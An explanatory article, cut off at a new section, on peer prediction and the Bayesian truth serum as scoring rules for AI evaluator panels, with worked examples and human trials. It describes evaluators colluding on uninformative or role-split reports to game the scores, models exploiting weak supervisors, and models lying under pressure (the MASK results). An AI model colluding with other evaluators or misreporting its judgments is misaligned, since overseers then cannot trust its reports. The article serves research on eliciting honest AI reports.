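# Peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum as ways to score AI evaluators when the truth is never revealed

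## Paying for honest answers that nobody can check

Peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum are methods for rewarding honest answers to questions that have no answer key. Both score an answer based on what other people or models said about the same question. They belong to mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies which rules lead self-interested people to act as the rule-maker wants. Their inventors designed them for people such as product reviewers, survey respondents and referees of academic papers. More recently, researchers have applied them to language models.

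Suppose a panel of AI evaluators has to judge whether a school reform left a town better able to govern itself thirty years later. Each evaluator reads council minutes, election returns and old newspapers, and reports "better" or "not better". People disagree about what self-government consists of, and even if they agreed, nobody could observe the same town without the reform. The reform's effect is therefore an unmeasured outcome, meaning one for which no agreed measurement or later resolution will ever exist. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, a review of more than 25 such methods, puts the causal effects of policies and long-term forecasts in this class. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, the paper that introduced peer prediction, add cases where only private parties know the facts, and cases where the judges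 help to bring the outcome about. For example, a committee member who predicts that an applicant will be rejected can make the prediction come true by vetoing the applicant.

Miller and colleagues describe two problems with simply believing what human raters say. Forming an opinion takes effort that mostly benefits others, and raters often have reasons to slant their answers. With AI evaluators, the need for a score is more basic. Whoever runs the panel has to rank the evaluators to decide which to keep, and whoever trains an evaluator needs a number for training to increase. If that number comes from a human reader who knows less about the town than the evaluator does, training will favour answers that satisfy the reader. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) starts from this problem, since models can learn to exploit a supervisor weaker than themselves.

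### Scoring a forecast when the outcome arrives

Statisticians have known for decades how to reward honest forecasts when the answer is eventually revealed. A scoring rule takes a probability forecast *P* and the event *x* that then happens, and returns a reward *S(P, x)*. The rule is proper if forecasters get the highest expected reward by stating what they believe, and strictly proper if any other forecast gives them a lower expected reward. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) trace the general idea back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952. Good proposed the logarithmic rule, in which the reward is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the event that happened.

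Take an evaluator that puts the probability of "better" at 0.8, and imagine for a moment that the truth will come out. If it states *r*, its expected score is

0.8 ln *r* + 0.2 ln(1 − *r*).

Stating 0.8 gives about −0.50, exaggerating to 0.95 gives −0.64, and hedging to 0.6 gives −0.59. The slope of the expression is 0.8/*r* − 0.2/(1 − *r*), which is zero only at *r* = 0.8, so the honest number scores higher than any other.

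The logarithm keeps evaluators from overstating their confidence. A simpler rule would pay the probability the evaluator gave to what happened, so a forecaster who said 0.8 would get 0.8 if the event occurred. An evaluator that is 80% sure and reports *r* would then expect 0.8*r* + 0.2(1 − *r*), which rises until *r* reaches 1, so it would do best by claiming certainty. The logarithmic rule prevents this by heavily penalizing confident mistakes. As *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) points out, a forecaster who gave zero probability to what happened scores minus infinity. Logarithmic scores are never positive, but adding a constant to every score can fix that without changing which report is best. Multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change the best report either. Miller and colleagues use the constant to make raters willing to take part and the multiplier to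 make the effort worthwhile.

All of this needs *x*, but *x* doesn't have to be certain to be revealed. Lehmann notes that a proper rule still works if verification is only possible, because a small chance of being scored just shrinks the expected reward by a constant factor. Someone could therefore collect honest forecasts about whether ten studies will replicate while planning to repeat only one of them. For the school reform, however, the chance is zero, so the logarithmic rule can't be applied. Lehmann advises using the truth where it is available, even occasionally. Under a proper rule, honesty maximizes an evaluator's expected reward whatever the other evaluators do, which is no longer guaranteed when evaluators are scored against each other.

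### What one evaluator's signal says about another's

A small model shows what could replace the missing outcome. The reform either left the town better able to govern itself or did not, and each evaluator gives both states a probability of 0.5 before reading anything. Each evaluator then privately draws a conclusion from the material, called its signal, which is right 80% of the time. Signals are independent given the state, meaning that once the state is fixed, one evaluator's mistake does not change the probability that another is mistaken. Each evaluator then submits a report to the mechanism, which may differ from its signal.

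Consider an evaluator whose signal is "better". By Bayes' rule it now gives that state a probability of 0.8. If the state is indeed "better", a peer (another evaluator on the panel) will see "better" with probability 0.8. If the first evaluator is mistaken, which has probability 0.2, the peer will see "better" only by making the same mistake, again with probability 0.2. The chance that the two signals match is therefore

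0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

Before the evaluator read anything, the probability that a peer would reach the same conclusion was 0.5. It is now 0.68, so the evaluator's conclusion about the town is also evidence about what a peer will conclude. This evidence is weaker than the evidence about the town itself, where the probability is 0.8, because the peer can be wrong too. But the mechanism will receive the peer's report, even though it never learns the state of the town, so it can use that report as the event *x* that the scoring rule was missing.

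Every mechanism in this field exploits the link between a rater's own signal and what that rater predicts about a peer's. Miller and colleagues call this link stochastic relevance. They show that it almost always holds, because when different states produce different patterns of signals, two distinct signals lead to the same prediction about a peer only by numerical coincidence. In their example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and a rater gets a favourable impression of a good product 85% of the time and of a bad product 45% of the time. A rater with a favourable impression expects the next rater to have one too with probability 0.71, compared with 0.54 for a rater with an unfavourable impression, which is a modest gap but large enough for a mechanism to use.

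The assumption most likely to fail is that the evaluators' signals are independent given the state. Suppose two evaluators rely on the same newspaper archive and copy its mistakes. Their signals then match every time, though each is still right only 80% of the time. We couldn't use the match rate to distinguish this pair from one that never errs.

The calculation also assumes a common prior, meaning that all evaluators start from the same probabilities over outcomes and signals, including how reliable each other's signals are. They may still disagree about the town, but only because they saw different things. Without a common prior, an evaluator might rate its own signal as 80% reliable and its peers' signals as only 30% reliable. After seeing "better", it would expect a peer to see "better" with probability 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.38, so it would consider the peer more likely to disagree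 than agree. Qiu and colleagues regard a shared prior as unrealistic and as the largest obstacle to using peer prediction in practice, since developers may train different models on different data. Lehmann points to the same problem in human panels, citing published forecasting data in which respondents held very different priors about the same quantity.

### Truthful and uninformative equilibria

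The simplest way to use the link is to give each evaluator one point if its report matches that of a randomly chosen peer. If the peers report honestly, an evaluator expects 0.68 points for reporting its signal and 0.32 for reporting the opposite. Honest reporting is therefore a truthful equilibrium, meaning that no evaluator gains by lying if the others report honestly. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) defines equilibrium formally in terms of strategies, which are rules that turn an evaluator's signal into a report. In equilibrium, no evaluator can raise its expected score by switching to another strategy.

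The argument for honesty depends on the condition that the others report honestly. If every evaluator instead reports "better" without looking at its signal, each earns a full point, and any evaluator that reports something else earns nothing. This is an uninformative equilibrium, meaning that the reports do not depend on the signals, yet no evaluator gains by changing its report alone. In this example, it also scores higher than honesty. If every evaluator tosses a coin, the result is another uninformative equilibrium, though it scores only 0.5 on average. Evaluators can reach either equilibrium without communicating. When they do coordinate on reports that score well without being honest, it is called collusion.

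Paying for matches has another defect, which doesn't appear when the prior is even. Suppose the prior probability of "better" is 0.9, perhaps because most reforms of this kind succeed, and the signals are unchanged. An evaluator that sees "not better" still gives "better" a probability of 0.69, and expects a peer to see "not better" with probability only 0.38. If the peer reports honestly, the evaluator can expect 0.38 points for honesty and 0.62 for lying. Truthful reporting is therefore no longer an equilibrium, and evaluators have an incentive to withhold the dissenting signals the panel was meant to collect. Miller and colleagues identified the same problem for a buyer who has a bad experience with a highly rated eBay seller. Their peer-prediction method instead scores the forecast that a report implies about a peer. The Bayesian truth serum, from Prelec's *A Bayesian truth serum for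 subjective data* (2004), favours answers that turn out more common than respondents collectively predicted.

### Honest does not mean correct

In this literature, an honest evaluator is one that reports its own signal. One evaluator in five on the panel will have the wrong signal, and if it reports that signal, it is honest but mistaken. Another might see "not better" but report "better" because that is the popular view. If "better" happens to be right, the report is accurate even though the evaluator was dishonest. *Truthful AI* (2021) similarly distinguishes an AI system's truthfulness, which relates its statements to the world, from its honesty, which also involves its beliefs.

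Accuracy and honesty also diverge in measurements. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) asked language models factual questions in neutral terms to establish what each model believed, then put the same models in situations that rewarded a false statement. They counted a statement as a lie when it contradicted the model's belief, and a belief as inaccurate when it contradicted the facts. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87) while honesty fell (−0.60). These models date from early 2025 or before, and the exact figures have surely changed since. Still, a more knowledgeable evaluator need not be a more honest one, so a panel cannot get honesty merely by using larger models.

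Ren and colleagues excluded questions whose answers are subjective or widely disputed, which would rule out the school reform. Their honesty test could in principle extend to it, since it compares a model only with itself, but their accuracy test could not. Even the honesty test faces a problem. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that honesty has no operational definition when researchers have no insight into what a model assesses to be true. Qiu and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that each model has a private "personal answer", which serves as the signal. But a model may not have one stable answer to a question about a town's civic health, and might give a different one each time someone rephrases the question.

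Honest reports are useful even though they can be wrong, because independent errors tend to cancel. If three evaluators have signals that are each right 80% of the time and report them honestly, the majority is right with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or about 0.90. If all three say "better" regardless of their signals, the majority is right with probability 0.5, no better than the prior.

Majority voting is an aggregation method, which combines reports that the evaluators have already given. Such a method may extract a good answer from honest reports, but it gives nobody a reason to be honest. An incentive mechanism is a payment rule that changes what the evaluators report. Even if it makes every report honest, the panel's organiser may still have to work out what the reports add up to. The two are easy to confuse because they often use the same inputs, and some methods that descend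 from peer prediction only aggregate. Qiu and colleagues list these separately from the methods meant to draw out honest answers, and Lehmann treats combining forecasts as a related but different problem.

### What a language model is paid in

For people, payment can be money, though Miller and colleagues note that points and privileges on a website often suffice. A language model has no use for either, but Qiu and colleagues describe two substitutes. In the first, training rewards high-scoring answers, which makes them more likely whether or not the model could explain the scoring rule. In the second, the model learns that it will be scored and reasons about how to maximise its score as it answers. The second route is closer to the human case and has the same weakness, since the model must work out, or take on trust, that honesty raises its score.

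Both routes let the score affect the answer. A developer can also compute the score afterwards, on answers from models that were neither trained on it nor told about it, and use it only to rank the models. That ranking may be good, but the equilibrium argument does not support it, because those models had no incentive to maximize the score. Whether the ranking tracks honesty is then an empirical question, and for the school reform there is no ground truth to test it against.

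## The Bayesian truth serum, 2004–2017

The method of Miller and colleagues requires the organiser to know the prior that the evaluators share, because the organiser has to work out what each report implies about a peer. For the school reform, nobody knows what the panel believed before it opened the archive. Prelec's Bayesian truth serum of 2004 avoids this problem by asking every respondent for a second number. The respondents still need a common prior, but the organiser no longer has to know it.

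### An answer and a prediction

Each respondent picks an answer from a fixed list, then predicts what share of the respondents will pick each answer. An evaluator on the school panel might answer "better" and predict that 68% of the panel will say the same. For each answer *k*, the organiser computes the actual share of respondents who gave it, *x̄ₖ*, and the geometric mean of all respondents' predictions of that share, *ȳₖ*. The geometric mean is found by averaging the logarithms of the predictions and exponentiating the result.

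A respondent who gave answer *k* receives an information score of

ln(*x̄ₖ* / *ȳₖ*).

This is positive when the answer turned out more common than the panel predicted and negative when it turned out less common. The respondent also receives a prediction score. If *yⱼ* is the share the respondent predicted for answer *j*, the prediction score is the sum over all answers of

*x̄ⱼ* ln(*yⱼ* / *x̄ⱼ*).

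The prediction score is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise. It applies the logarithmic rule to a randomly drawn respondent's answer, so stating an honest prediction is optimal. The total score is the information score plus the prediction score, which is multiplied by a weight the organiser can choose.

Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, explain why the first score favours honesty, using the question of whether you have ever exaggerated your tax deductions. People who have done so think the practice is more common than people who haven't do, and both groups know this. An exaggerator therefore expects the panel's average prediction to be too low, because scrupulous respondents will give lower predictions, and so expects "yes" to be surprisingly common. A scrupulous respondent reasons the same way about "no".

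On the school panel, an evaluator whose signal is "better" expects 68% of its peers to agree. It expects those peers to predict 68%, as it does, and the other 32% to predict only 32%. It therefore expects the average prediction to be 0.68 × 0.68 + 0.32 × 0.32, or about 56%, well below 68%.

The argument requires respondents to treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's. Psychologists have a lot of data on this. Weaver and Prelec cite a 1977 experiment in which Ross, Greene and House asked students whether they would walk around campus wearing a sign that read "Repent". The students who were willing gave higher estimates of how many others would agree to do it. Psychologists considered this a bias, which they called the "false consensus" effect, until Dawes argued that it is reasonable to learn something from a sample of one.

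### The school panel, scored

Take a very large panel and suppose the reform did leave the town better able to govern itself. Then 80% of the evaluators say "better" and predict 68% for that answer, while 20% say "not better" and predict 32% for "better". The geometric mean of the predictions for "better" is

0.68^0.8 × 0.32^0.2 ≈ 0.585,

and for "not better" it is about 0.372. "Better" therefore earns ln(0.8/0.585), or about +0.31, and "not better" earns ln(0.2/0.372), or about −0.62. If the reform failed, the two scores swap.

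An evaluator with the signal "better" doesn't know which state it is in, but puts the first at 0.8. It expects

0.8 × 0.31 − 0.2 × 0.62 ≈ +0.13

from honesty and 0.8 × (−0.62) + 0.2 × 0.31, or about −0.43, from lying.

Simple matching failed when the prior probability of "better" was 0.9, because it rewarded dissenters for conforming. Under the serum, a dissenter should report "not better", even though it still thinks the reform probably worked and expects only 38% of its peers to give the same answer. Evaluators who saw "better" will predict just 22% for "not better", so even a minority answer can be more common than the panel predicted. The dissenter expects to score about +0.13 for honesty and −0.31 for conforming. The gain comes almost entirely from the less likely state, in which the reform failed and "not better" scores 0.85. If the reform worked, "not better" scores about −0.19.

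### Why the scores add up to zero

If the information score and the prediction score have equal weight, the scores of all respondents sum to zero. Averaged over the panel, the information score is the sum over answers of *x̄ₖ* ln(*x̄ₖ*/*ȳₖ*), and the prediction score is the same sum with the fraction inverted. In the large panel above, the average information score is +0.13 and the average prediction score is −0.13. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), who use the serum as a training reward for a language model in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, point out that the scores sum to zero for every possible set of reports, in equilibrium or not.

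Under simple matching, a panel that always said "better" scored higher than an honest one. Under the equally weighted serum, both panels average exactly zero, as does a panel whose members all report the opposite of their signals. No agreement that includes the whole panel can raise its average score. But this property doesn't favour honesty either, because the uninformative equilibrium still exists, gives the same average score, and doesn't require evaluators to read what they are judging.

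The organiser could favour honest panels by giving the prediction score half weight. An honest panel then averages about +0.06, while a panel that always says "better" and predicts 100% still gets zero. But this change also rewards collusion again. If all the evaluators say "better" while each predicts that only 1% will, each gets an information score of ln(1/0.01), or 4.6, and loses half of that through the prediction score, for a total of 2.3. Any single evaluator would gain by correcting its prediction, so the scheme isn't an equilibrium and the evaluators would need to coordinate to sustain it.

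Even with equal weights, part of a panel can collude to take points from the rest. Suppose 30% of a large panel agree to say "not better" whatever they read, and to predict that 65% of the panel will say the same. The other 70% are honest and don't know about the pact. Averaged over the two states, each member of the bloc gains about 0.18 on the information score and loses about 0.10 on the prediction score, for a small net gain of around 0.075 per question. The bloc can do this without opening the archive, and the honest evaluators lose about 0.03 each as a result.

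### Large panels, common priors and the repairs

Prelec's theorem requires a panel large enough that no single report noticeably moves the averages. It also requires a common prior, which implies that everyone with the same opinion makes the same prediction. Weaver and Prelec doubt that real surveys meet either requirement. In practice, respondents who share an opinion make quite different predictions, and the idea of a belief held before having an opinion "probably has little psychological reality". Lehmann notes that researchers could use the serum's data to check whether respondents share a prior, but that no study has reported doing so.

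Without a common prior, an evaluator can expect to score higher by lying, even if everyone else is honest. The evaluator in the previous section that distrusts its peers expects only 38% of them to agree with it after it sees "better". If it also thinks those peers will each predict 68% for their own answer, it expects the average prediction for "better" to be about 46%. Its honest answer would then be less common than predicted, so it expects to score −0.18 for reporting that answer and +0.15 for lying.

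The Bayesian truth serum requires a large panel, and with a small one it can reward lying. Witkowski and Parkes (2014), in *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations*, a corrected version of their 2012 paper, give an example with three raters. Each rater has an 80% chance of a favourable impression in one state, which has probability 0.7, and a 10% chance in the other. A rater with a favourable impression expects a total score of −0.450 from honesty and +0.298 from lying. The finite version of the formula leaves out two raters when counting answers, and adds one to the count for each answer to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. With three raters, this leaves one report to count, so the recorded share of favourable answers is either one third or two thirds. Even if the remaining rater agrees, two thirds is below the 76% that the honest rater predicted, so the formula treats the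 honest answer as surprisingly uncommon. The number of raters needed depends on the prior, which the organiser doesn't know. A rater who predicts exactly 0% or 100% can also lose an unlimited number of points.

Their repair, the robust Bayesian truth serum, keeps both questions and changes the scoring. Call three school evaluators A, B and C. To score A's answer, the mechanism raises B's prediction if A answers "better" and lowers it otherwise. The size of the shift is the distance from B's prediction to 0% or 100%, whichever is nearer. The mechanism then scores the result as a forecast of C's answer. Suppose A's signal is "better". If A reports it, a prediction of 68% from B becomes 100%, and a prediction of 32% becomes 64%. If A lies, they become 36% and 0%.

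The forecast *y* earns 2*y* − *y*² if C says "better" and 1 − *y*² if C says "not better". Under this quadratic rule, the expected score falls with the squared distance between the forecast and the right probability. Someone who knew both A's and B's signals would put the probability that C says "better" at 76% if both had seen "better" and at 50% if they had disagreed. A's honesty puts the forecast nearer to the right probability in both cases (100% rather than 36% in the first, and 64% rather than 0% in the second). A expects a score of 0.75 from honesty and 0.61 from lying. A second quadratic score rewards A's own prediction of C's answer. Neither score is ever negative, so nobody ends up owing money.

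Witkowski and Parkes proved that this works for two-answer questions with any panel of three or more and any common prior that meets some mild conditions. Lehmann reports that Radanovic and Faltings (2013) extended the result to questions with more than two answers, again with a minimum of three respondents. Their later mechanisms, which penalize respondents whose predictions don't fit their answers, need neither a large crowd nor a common prior.

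Another method by Witkowski and Parkes doesn't assume a common prior, but it has to question each respondent both before and after the signal arrives. That suits a buyer who hasn't yet received the product, but not a voter who already has an opinion when the pollster calls. It also suits an AI evaluator, at least if its training didn't already cover the town, because the organiser decides when to hand over the archive.

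### Trials on people

To test whether the serum makes people more honest, researchers need questions on which they can detect lies. Weaver and Prelec asked people which brand names, historical figures and scientific terms they recognized. A third of the items were made up. The scoring formula didn't use information about which items were fake, so the share of fake items that people claimed to recognize measured untruthfulness independently. This share also reflected carelessness, which the serum is supposed to discourage too.

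In the first experiment, 133 people said whether they recognized each of 72 items. Some were told that a method published in *Science* scored honest answers higher on average, and that the top third of scorers would get $25 each. In the control group, a random third got $25. Some people in each group also earned ten cents for every item they claimed to recognize. A second experiment, with 117 students and 60 items, raised that bonus to 25 cents, paid serum scores item by item and, after each answer, showed people what they had earned.

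| Share of fake items "recognized" | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 20% | 24% |
| Bonus for claiming recognition | 42% | 55% |
| Serum | 14% | 13% |
| Serum and bonus | 14% | 16% |

Recognition of the real items barely changed under the serum, so people weren't just saying no to everything. The serum had a large effect and nearly cancelled the effect of paying people directly to exaggerate.

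However, when Weaver and Prelec applied the formula to the people in the first experiment who had only the bonus, claiming to know a fake item scored higher (+0.23) than admitting ignorance (+0.08). Apparently people exaggerated without realising how much everyone else was exaggerating, and in such a group the serum would have rewarded lying. In the second experiment, the serum did not work at all on three fake items. More than half of the respondents under the serum claimed to know the grammatical term "interjunction", and 43% claimed to know a third *Sister Act* film. Weaver and Prelec think many of these people sincerely believed the items were real because they resembled real ones. If so, a reward for honesty could not have corrected their answers.

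Weaver and Prelec also compared the serum with a signed oath to tell the truth. Among 70 people who earned a bonus for claiming recognition, those who took the oath claimed to recognize 52% of the fakes, compared with 21% for those under the serum. There was no untreated group, so the oath may have had some effect as well. In a final experiment, 114 participants with usable data voted on whether to give $4 each to a public arts agency. The share in favour was 44% when the vote was binding, 76% when it was hypothetical, and 47% when it was hypothetical but the serum scored the answers.

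That last result was weaker in a similar experiment by Barrage and Lee (2010), which Lehmann describes. In it, 40% voted for a real donation, 81% for a hypothetical one and 66% under the serum. A warning that people tend to overstate their generosity worked equally well.

Prelec and two colleagues also tested the serum on questions where the truth is embarrassing to admit. They e-mailed 5,964 psychologists at major American universities to ask whether they had engaged in any of ten questionable research practices, and 2,155 responded. Because the survey was anonymous, the researchers could not pay respondents personally. Instead, they told the serum group that the size of a donation to a charity of each respondent's choice would depend on how truthful the answers were, and told the control group only that there would be a donation. In the control group, 15.6% admitted to stopping data collection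 early because they had the result they wanted, compared with 22.5% in the serum group. For presenting an unexpected finding as if it had been predicted, the rates were 27% and 35%. Only these two of the ten differences remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Admissions of falsifying data were 0.6% in the control group and 1.7% in the serum group, a difference that could be due to chance. Nobody could check these answers, unlike those about the fake items, so interpreting the higher rates as greater honesty requires assuming that psychologists hide misconduct more often than they invent it, which seems safe.

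Lehmann has a more basic objection to nearly all of this evidence. The participants didn't know the formula, only that a method would reward the truth. If they believed that, they would have behaved the same way whether or not anyone computed a score. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and concludes that it works. He also points out that what participants are told may be false, since honesty earns the highest reward only if the others are honest and the theorem's assumptions hold. In a trial by Frank and colleagues (2017), people reported their own coin flips and dice rolls, with extra pay for heads and high numbers. Telling them about the truth-detecting algorithm reduced cheating, and showing them their scores added little. Baillon and colleagues (2022) found no difference between serum payments and a flat fee on questions about health, well-being and language knowledge, though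 serum respondents were slightly less likely to keep a pre-selected answer.

One of Weaver and Prelec's experiments avoids the objection. They gave 27 people the 60-item list with no explanation and no request for honesty, and showed them what they earned after each item. These people claimed to know 19% of the fakes overall, compared with 13% for the group that had heard about the serum. But their rate fell as they went along, and in the last quarter of the list it was the lowest of any group, although only the difference from the control group was statistically significant. People can evidently learn from the payments alone. However, the payments were fixed amounts taken from the earlier serum group, whose members had mostly been honest. The 27 participants weren't playing against each other, so the experiment couldn't show whether a group that starts without any explanation would reach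 the truthful equilibrium.

Lehmann calls the overall empirical evidence for the serum and its relatives "limited and generally weak", and he doesn't yet recommend using them in science, policy or business. His conclusion is hard to dispute for people, but it applies less to a language model in training, because training doesn't depend on the model trusting the formula. The 27 participants are the closest human parallel, but they are a very small sample.

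### The surprisingly popular answer

In 2017 Prelec, Seung and McCoy used the same two questions to choose an answer from a group's responses rather than to reward the respondents. Their "surprisingly popular" rule, published in *Nature*, is an alternative to majority voting. It selects the answer whose actual share most exceeds the share people predicted. MIT's *Bayesian truth serum*, a page on the underlying research, calls what the predictions reveal "meta-knowledge", or knowledge of what other people know.

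In an invented example, a crowd is asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but Philadelphia is far better known. 60% say yes and predict that 90% of the crowd will agree. The other 40% know the capital is Harrisburg but expect most people to get it wrong, so they predict that 80% will say yes. The average prediction is therefore 86% for "yes" and 14% for "no". Because "no" actually gets 40%, more than predicted, the rule correctly picks it over the majority's answer. "No" beats its prediction because the minority anticipates the majority's mistake and the majority expects few people to disagree.

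Chen, Mueller-Frank and Pai (2026) point out in *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs* that the surprisingly popular rule is only certain to work when there are two possible states of the world, and even then under fairly strong assumptions. They propose a method for any finite number of states. Everyone states a probability for each state, and a few people, at least as many as there are states, also predict the crowd's average probabilities. The organiser uses these predictions to solve a set of linear equations for what the average would be in each state, then picks the state whose average best fits the one observed. In their experiment, where people forecast the price ranges of NFTs (tradable digital collectibles), this method beat both majority voting and the surprisingly popular rule.

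Chen and colleagues still assume that most people's signals are nearly independent once the state is fixed. They warn that this assumption is poor in politics, where everyone may be relying on the same few unreliable news sources. The surprisingly popular rule fails in the same circumstances. Suppose the school reform achieved nothing, but the town's newspaper ran a glowing series about it, and 80% of the evaluators conclude "better" after reading it. They predict that 68% of evaluators will answer "better", and the other 20% predict 32%, because none of them suspects a common source of error. The average prediction is 61% and the actual share is 80%, so "better" is both the majority answer and the surprisingly popular one. The serum would give each of the mistaken evaluators a score of +0.31, the same as when the reform has worked.

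## Peer prediction and equilibria in which reports say nothing, 2005–2014

In the peer-prediction method, which Miller and colleagues published in *Management Science* in 2005, evaluators give only an answer, without the second number that the serum requires. The organiser works out the prediction that answer implies.

### From a report to a forecast

The organiser assigns each evaluator a peer. When the evaluator reports "better", the organiser uses that report to calculate how likely the peer is to report "better" too. On the school panel with an even prior, the probability is 0.68. The organiser then treats 0.68 as the evaluator's forecast and scores it with a proper scoring rule, using the peer's report as the outcome. The evaluator never has to state or calculate a probability.

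Under the logarithmic rule, an evaluator that matches its peer gets ln 0.68, or −0.386, and one that doesn't gets ln 0.32, or −1.139. Suppose its signal is "better" and the peer is honest. It expects

0.68 ln 0.68 + 0.32 ln 0.32 ≈ −0.627

from reporting its signal, and

0.68 ln 0.32 + 0.32 ln 0.68 ≈ −0.898

from lying. The figures are the same for the signal "not better", so honest reporting is a truthful equilibrium.

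With an even prior, peer prediction has only two possible scores, one for a match and one for a mismatch, so it rewards agreement as simple matching does, but with different numbers. The two methods differ when the prior is uneven. With the 90% prior, for example, simple matching rewards dissenters for conforming. Under peer prediction, the organiser scores a dissenter's honest report as a 62% forecast that its peer will say "better", which is what the dissenter believes, and scores a conforming report as a 78% forecast. The dissenter therefore expects a higher score from honesty (−0.67) than from conforming (−0.74). Miller and colleagues get a similar gap in their product-rating example, where a rater with an unfavourable impression expects −0.69 from honesty and −0.75 from lying.

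These gaps are small, but the organiser can widen them with the same multiplier used to reward effort. On the panel with the even prior, an evaluator that doesn't open the archive has a 50% chance of matching an honest peer and an expected score of −0.763. Reading the archive raises that expected score by about 0.136. If the effort of reading is equivalent to losing one point, the organiser has to multiply the scores by at least 7.4 to make reading worthwhile.

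### What the organiser has to know

The organiser has to know the probability of each signal in each state of the world, as well as the evaluators' shared prior. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating these from past ratings. A review site could sort its products into nine types, from those that 10% of raters liked to those that 90% liked, and count how many products of each type it has seen, without knowing which were really good. An organiser with reports on several hundred earlier reforms could measure how often two evaluators agree and use that number directly. But the estimate is only right if those reports were honest.

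A wrong estimate of the prior can remove the incentive to report honestly. Suppose the organiser assumes an even prior while the evaluators privately think that 90% of such reforms succeed. The organiser then scores every report as a 68% forecast that another evaluator will agree. An evaluator that sees "not better" expects a score of −0.85 if it reports honestly and −0.68 if it lies, so it lies. Miller and colleagues propose letting raters state their prior beliefs separately, preferably before they see the product, and using those beliefs to calculate the scores.

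Peer prediction is harder when a rater knows something about its peer that the organiser doesn't ask about. Miller and colleagues imagine an economist on a mixed review panel who has an opinion of a proposal and a hunch about how the computer scientists will judge it. The economist can predict the next report better than the organiser can, and may shade her own report to bring the organiser's forecast closer to her hunch. They compare this to an economic model of "yes men", employees who say what they think the boss will think. They advise asking about enough separate aspects of the proposal that no such private knowledge is left over. That seems optimistic for a question as broad as whether a town governs itself better.

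### A constant answer that beats honesty

Even an organiser who knows the prior perfectly can't stop the panel from settling on untruthful reports. If every evaluator always reports "better", every pair matches and each evaluator scores −0.386, above the −0.627 it would expect on an honest panel. An evaluator that deviates gets −1.139. The table compares four equilibria under the logarithmic rule and under a payment of one point for agreement.

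| What every evaluator does | Logarithmic score | Points for agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Reports its signal | −0.627 | 0.68 |
| Reports the opposite of its signal | −0.627 | 0.68 |
| Tosses a coin | −0.763 | 0.50 |
| Always says "better" | −0.386 | 1.00 |

Jurca and Faltings (2009), in *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*, explain why changing the scoring rule won't help when a question has two answers and each report is compared with a single peer's. For honesty to be an equilibrium, a "better" report must earn more than a "not better" report when the peer says "better", and less when the peer says "not better". Both constant answers are therefore equilibria, and the largest payment in the scheme is for a match on one of the two answers. A panel that always gives that answer collects the largest payment every time. Honest evaluators earn less on average because they sometimes match on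 the other answer and sometimes don't match at all.

Their example involves customers rating a plumber. A complaint earns $2.62 if another customer also complains, praise earns $1.54 if another customer also praises, and a mismatch earns nothing. Honest customers average about $1.40. They would earn more if they all praised the plumber whatever happened, and the most if they all complained. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) confirms that the truthful equilibrium of peer prediction typically doesn't pay the most.

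Miller and colleagues knew that raters could collude. One of their defences is to subtract another rater's score from each rater's own, so that the total is always zero. This has the same benefit and limits as the equally weighted serum. They thought it unclear whether part of a panel could gain at the expense of the rest. They suggested choosing the peers at random after the reports are in, and calling in an outside expert when the ratings look suspicious.

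We can work out how large such a group has to be on the school panel. Suppose a fraction *f* of the evaluators always says "better" and the rest are honest. An evaluator that sees "not better" will find a random peer agreeing with it with probability 0.68(1 − *f*), which falls below one half once *f* is more than about 0.26. The group then outscores the honest evaluators even if reading takes no effort, and an honest evaluator that sees "not better" would score higher by joining the group. In a panel of three, one evaluator that always says "better" is enough, because it makes up half of everyone else's peers.

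### Paying for near-agreement

Jurca and Faltings tried to remove the constant equilibria by comparing each report with several others. They used a computer to find the cheapest payments that satisfy a list of conditions. When the only condition is that honesty be an equilibrium, the cheapest scheme pays an evaluator only if the whole panel agrees with it, which makes it about as vulnerable to collusion as a scheme can be. When they added the condition that unanimity must not be an equilibrium, the cheapest payments mostly rewarded an evaluator for agreeing with all but one of its peers.

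Suppose there are four school evaluators with the even prior. Each earns a point if exactly two of its three peers give the same answer. The organiser also pays a tiny amount to an evaluator who disagrees with three unanimous peers. An evaluator with the signal "better" has a 33% chance that exactly two peers saw "better" and a 15% chance that exactly two saw "not better", so it should report honestly if its peers do. If everyone always says "better", nobody earns a point, and each could collect the tiny payment by dissenting. The scheme needs at least four evaluators because it must reward the two answers at different splits of the peers' reports, and neither split can be unanimous.

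The evaluators can also collude by taking different roles. If three always say "better" and the fourth always says "not better", each of the three earns a full point and the fourth gets the tiny payment. Nobody gains by switching, and the evaluators average 0.75 points each, more than twice what they would earn by being honest. Jurca and Faltings argue that this is harder to organise among strangers online, since someone has to tell each participant which role to play. It might not be hard for AI evaluators that can see their own position in a list. Because the prior in this example is even, a panel that always reports the opposite of what it saw earns as much as an honest one. No payment rule can separate these two panels, because swapping the labels leaves the probabilities unchanged.

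Jurca and Faltings consider several kinds of collusion, which differ in whether all or only some evaluators take part, whether they can use different strategies, and whether they can pay each other. If everyone colludes and the winners can compensate the losers, no scheme works, because the coalition picks whatever reports earn the largest total. The same is true of a single operator who controls every account, since it doesn't care which account gets the money. Where a solution exists, the organiser still needs to know the prior and the signal probabilities.

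### Paying more for rarer answers

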